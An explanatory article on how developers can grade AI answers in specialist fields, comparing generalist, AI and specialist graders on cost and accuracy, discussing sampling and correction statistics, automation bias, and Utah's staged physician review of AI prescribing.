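Suppose a US federal court enters judgment in a civil case on March 2, 2026, and the losing side asks an AI how long it has to appeal. Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure normally allows 30 days, until April 1, or 60 days, until May 1, if the federal government is a party. A generalist who has the rule and knows who the parties are can grade the AI's answer in a few minutes. Missing the deadline could end the case, but a lawyer's opinion adds little when the rule is this definite. However, some motions after a trial, such as a timely request for a new one, restart the clock. A lawyer should therefore choose the source the generalist uses and list the facts that would require sending a question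 back to a lawyer.

A reviewer can't tell whether a drug plan is good by checking it against a single source. The plan for the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet largely followed the heart failure guidelines but did not account for one of her existing drugs causing the swelling. Contracts raise the same problem. If a model reviews a clause that limits a software supplier's liability to one month's fees, it might explain the clause accurately. A lawyer acting for the customer would also ask whether the limit applies if the supplier leaks the customer's data, and might advise against signing. A generalist could confirm the model's whole explanation without noticing that it left out this question.

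### Pay and supply

PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, experts in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120. CBS News found a listing for generalists at $50 an hour and one for psychiatry experts at up to $350, while the average for jobs that Mercor recruits for was $105. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling by an expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour.

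Many of these are the highest rates recruiters advertise, and they don't show how many hours of work are available or how many qualified people accept. Data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, so supply is growing, but that category includes generalists. A high hourly rate is also weak evidence that a developer can find two specialists in a rare disease.

The cost of a grade depends on time as well as pay. A generalist paid $50 an hour who spends 20 minutes searching for an answer costs about $17. A lawyer paid $400 an hour who already knows the answer and needs two minutes costs about $13.

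### Combining cheaper graders with a specialist sample

When specialists can't grade everything, generalists or an AI grader can grade all the answers, and specialists can grade a random sample that includes answers the first graders passed. The developer can then compare the two sets of grades to estimate how many errors the first graders missed.

The score from the first round of grading can be badly wrong on its own, even with thousands of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI grader that caught 70% of wrong answers and passed 90% of correct ones in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The usual 95% confidence interval around the grader's score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels where the grader's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled out.

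Suppose a developer has 2,000 answers to legal questions. Generalists with source documents mark all of them and flag 250 as wrong. Lawyers then mark 400 answers chosen at random, without seeing the generalists' verdicts. For simplicity, assume that the lawyers are always right and that the sample matches the full set exactly.

| | Lawyers find an error | Lawyers find no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
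| Generalists flagged it | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Generalists passed it | 8 | 342 | 350 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The generalists caught 32 of the 40 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 80%, and passed 342 of the 360 correct ones, a specificity of 95%. They flagged 12.5% of the full set, so the formula for working back from a measured error rate gives

(0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10.

The model is therefore wrong about 10% of the time. At the advertised rates, the work would cost $50,000.

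| | Answers | Minutes each | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists at $50 an hour | 2,000 | 6 | 200 | $10,000 |
| Lawyers at $400 an hour | 400 | 15 | 100 | $40,000 |
| Both | | | 300 | $50,000 |
| Lawyers for everything | 2,000 | 15 | 500 | $200,000 |

The sample is large enough to give a useful error rate but only a rough estimate of the generalists' sensitivity, because that estimate rests on just 40 wrong answers. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Rare errors are even harder to measure. Even if the lawyers had found nothing wrong in the 350 passed answers they read, as many as 13 of the 1,750 that the generalists passed could still be wrong. Where a single error could kill someone, a developer may need specialists to read every answer of that kind.

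### Why specialists should see more than the flagged answers

Lawyers who also read unflagged answers can find errors that the generalists missed. If the lawyers read only the 250 flagged answers, they would cost $25,000 instead of $40,000. They would confirm 160 errors and clear the other 90 answers. The developer would then report an error rate of 8%, which leaves out the 40 errors the generalists missed, and the generalists would appear to have caught every error.

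The model looks better when the generalists catch fewer errors. If they caught only 30%, they would flag 150 answers and the lawyers would confirm 60 errors. The developer would report an error rate of 3% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and would also pay the lawyers less.

Medical researchers have long known about verification bias, which arises when only people with a positive screening test get the definitive test, so cases that screening missed stay hidden. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that a developer can make the same mistake by mainly checking a model's answers with low reported confidence. Models are often wrong when their reported confidence is high, and such a check would find too few of those errors.

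Specialists can still read extra flagged answers if the developer wants to find more errors to fix. The developer needs to keep those answers separate from the random sample, or give them less weight when calculating the error rate.

### When the corrected error rate is worth calculating

In this example, the lawyers found errors in 40 of 400 randomly chosen answers, which already gives an error rate of 10%. The correction formula gives the same figure but is slightly less precise.

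A better way to use the generalists' work is to estimate the error rate separately for flagged and passed answers. The lawyers found errors in 64% of the flagged answers in their sample and 2.3% of the passed ones. Weighting these by the share of all 2,000 answers in each group gives

0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023 ≈ 0.10.

The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error for all three methods, first for these generalists and then for ones who catch only 30% of errors.

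| Method | Generalists catch 80% | Generalists catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' count alone | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±2.8 points | ±8.9 points |
| Flagged and passed answers weighted separately | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points |

To get a margin of 1.9 points from their count alone, the lawyers would have to read about 635 answers instead of 400. The extra reading would cost $23,500, more than twice what the generalists cost. But if the generalists caught only 30% of errors, using them would save about $2,800 in lawyers' fees, so a developer who wanted only the error rate should spend the whole budget on lawyers.

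Choi and colleagues worked out when the correction needs fewer human grades than a simple count. With e for the true error rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the condition is

[(1 − e)√(c(1 − c)) + e√(s(1 − s))]² / (s + c − 1)² < e(1 − e).

This assumes that the first graders' verdicts cost nothing and that the developer can choose the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for the sample. In the example, the left side is 0.099 and the right side is 0.090, so the correction narrowly fails to meet the condition. With a sensitivity of 30%, the left side is about 0.94. When graders flag right and wrong answers at similar rates, the denominator is small, and dividing by it magnifies every sampling error.

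With most AI graders, the correction also doesn't reduce the number of human grades needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The correction would have saved human grades in only six of the 56 pairs of grader and graded model, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet the correction would have needed about four times as many human grades as a simple count. A grader that accepts nearly every answer can look accurate when the model it grades is usually right.

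High specialist fees don't change this. In the six successful pairs, the correction became cheaper once the cost of a human grade passed a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A lawyer's 15-minute grade at $400 an hour costs $100, which is above all six thresholds, but in the other 50 pairs no price would have made the correction worthwhile. Professional answers have no answer key like the one in these tests, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

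Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough there for the correction to beat human grading alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. They also show that one advantage of the correction is that a developer can reuse it on new answers that contain more or fewer errors than the old sample, as long as the graders still catch the same share of errors. But that share can differ between models, so specialists need to grade at least a small sample for each new model.

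Choosing the sample more carefully can also save specialist time. To estimate how closely an AI grader's scores follow those of people, Unell and colleagues drew 20 random samples and kept the one in which the grader's agreement with other AI models was closest to its level on the full set. People then graded only that sample. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with a single random sample, so about a third fewer human grades were needed for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset it saved up to $1,042.

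The method is useful for checking whether an AI grader is good enough overall, but it relies on AI models to identify typical samples, and they may all miss the same drug interaction. The estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be right on average. A developer who needs to know how often a model gives dangerous advice should keep a random sample.

### Choosing specialists and giving them what they need

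Asking for a "lawyer" or "doctor" is too broad. For the question about a New York deposit, the developer needs someone licensed in New York who has recently handled tenancy cases. The developer can check the licence on a public register, ask what share of the person's work in the last year or two involved such cases, and give them a short test to see whether they find known errors.

Specialists should not know which model wrote an answer or what earlier graders decided. They also need a set of dated sources, so that two lawyers don't apply rules from different years. They should be free to consult other sources too.

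Specialists also need to be able to abstain, an option that Google largely took away from its contractors in 2024. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends "in-between" labels for doubtful cases, so that a team can find them and deal with them separately. The developer should pass any answers on which specialists abstain to someone better qualified instead of dropping them. If the lawyers in the example abstained on 20 answers and ten of those were wrong, leaving out all 20 would lower the error rate from 10% to 7.9%.

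Time limits can make specialists careless, so a developer should time a few of them before setting a schedule. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush. Making it no harder to flag an error than to pass an answer also helps. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-written labels for tables of emissions data. Those who had to correct each label they marked wrong made significantly fewer corrections and missed more errors. A developer who wants a written explanation for each error should therefore ask for a sentence about passed answers too, or collect the explanations later.

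Opinions differ on whether a second reader is worth the money. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good. This avoids long arguments and keeps the standard consistent. It makes sense for a company improving its own product, but nobody will notice if the expert is out of date or has an unusual view, as one of the three psychiatrists may have had. A second reader is worth the modest expense when a score will be published or a decision concerns patient safety.

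In the legal example, the lawyers and generalists disagreed on 26 of the 400 answers. A second lawyer could read those, plus 24 chosen at random from the rest to look for mistakes both groups had made. Reading all 50 at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours and add $5,000 to the cost. The second lawyer should grade before seeing any earlier grades, since the guide to scientific images warns that reviewers may anchor on existing labels.

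Finally, readers need a published account of the grading if they are to judge how far to trust the score. It should cover:

- the graders' fields, licences, jurisdictions and recent practice;
- which answers each group graded, and how the developer chose them;
- the date of the sources they used;
- whether they saw an AI model's verdict first;
- how often they abstained or disagreed, and who made the final decision.

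### Specialists who see an AI suggestion first

Experiments suggest that if a developer tries to save time by showing specialists an AI grader's verdict and asking them to confirm it, many will follow the AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

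| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't include how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions doing harm and how much from right ones helping. The AI product was also fictional, and people may treat a tool they have used for months differently.

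*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger study, a simulated diagnostic test in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with wrong AI advice than with none. Right advice helped them a great deal. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. Both findings are a problem for professional grading, where the answers that most need a specialist are often the hardest to check.

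Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could hardly tell which physicians had the chatbot's help from their notes, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But physicians could still have followed bad advice in a few cases without changing the overall results. Physicians who examine a patient also have their own information to compare with the AI's, while a grader may have only the text.

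Specialists, like generalist raters, should therefore record their own verdict before they see the AI's. They can then read the AI's objections and revise their verdict. The developer should keep both the original and any revised verdict, and use the original to measure the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* warns that biased reference labels can reward people for making the same errors as the model.

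### Staged review in Utah

In a trial of AI prescribing, Utah is reducing specialist review in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering Utah patients acne prescriptions chosen by its AI. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI picks from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

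| Stage | Physicians' review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 patients | Review prescriptions each week, after the AI has sent them |
| After 500 patients | Check at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

The Utah Office of AI Policy requires two Utah-licensed physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. Review can move to the second stage only if the physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI hasn't missed any "hard stops", which are rules that make it refuse a case or pass it to a person, for instance because the patient is pregnant or under 18. Physicians also review every reported side effect and every clinical disagreement, and a severe one halts the AI's independent prescribing. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews. John Whyte, who heads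 the American Medical Association, still objects that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and doubts that they can meet the standards required of physicians.

The trial tests an AI in use, not answers for a benchmark, but a developer could introduce an AI grader in much the same way. Specialists would check all its verdicts at first, then a random sample, and return to checking everything if they found a serious miss. Utah's comparisons share some weaknesses with other measures of agreement, though, because physicians who approve a prescription that the AI has already written may be too ready to agree with it. The state has reported that physicians in an earlier trial, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is weaker evidence if they saw the AI's recommendation first.

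A record with no missed hard stops is also weaker evidence if few patients should have triggered one. If only five of the first 100 patients should have, an AI that misses 30% of hard stops would still have a 17% chance of catching all five. The developer of an AI grader has the same problem when a sample contains few wrong answers, and may have to add answers with known errors.

Such checks could be more informative if they were done separately for each type of work, as in Utah's Doctronic trial. Physicians originally had to check 250 renewals in total before the AI could send renewals directly to pharmacists. They now have to check 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with one group doesn't qualify the AI to renew drugs in another. A developer could likewise require an AI grader to pass separate tests on drug doses, contract clauses and tax calculations before using it for each.

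Thresholds also vary. For another company, Legion Health, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 renewal requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 retrospectively and must agree with more than 99% before the company can move to monthly random samples.

Those later samples work well for finding common problems, but rare ones take longer to find. If Nolla's AI wrote 200 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 20 at random, a fault that affected one prescription in 100 would appear in the sample in only about 18% of months. Checking this few may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be a poor safeguard for a drug such as warfarin.
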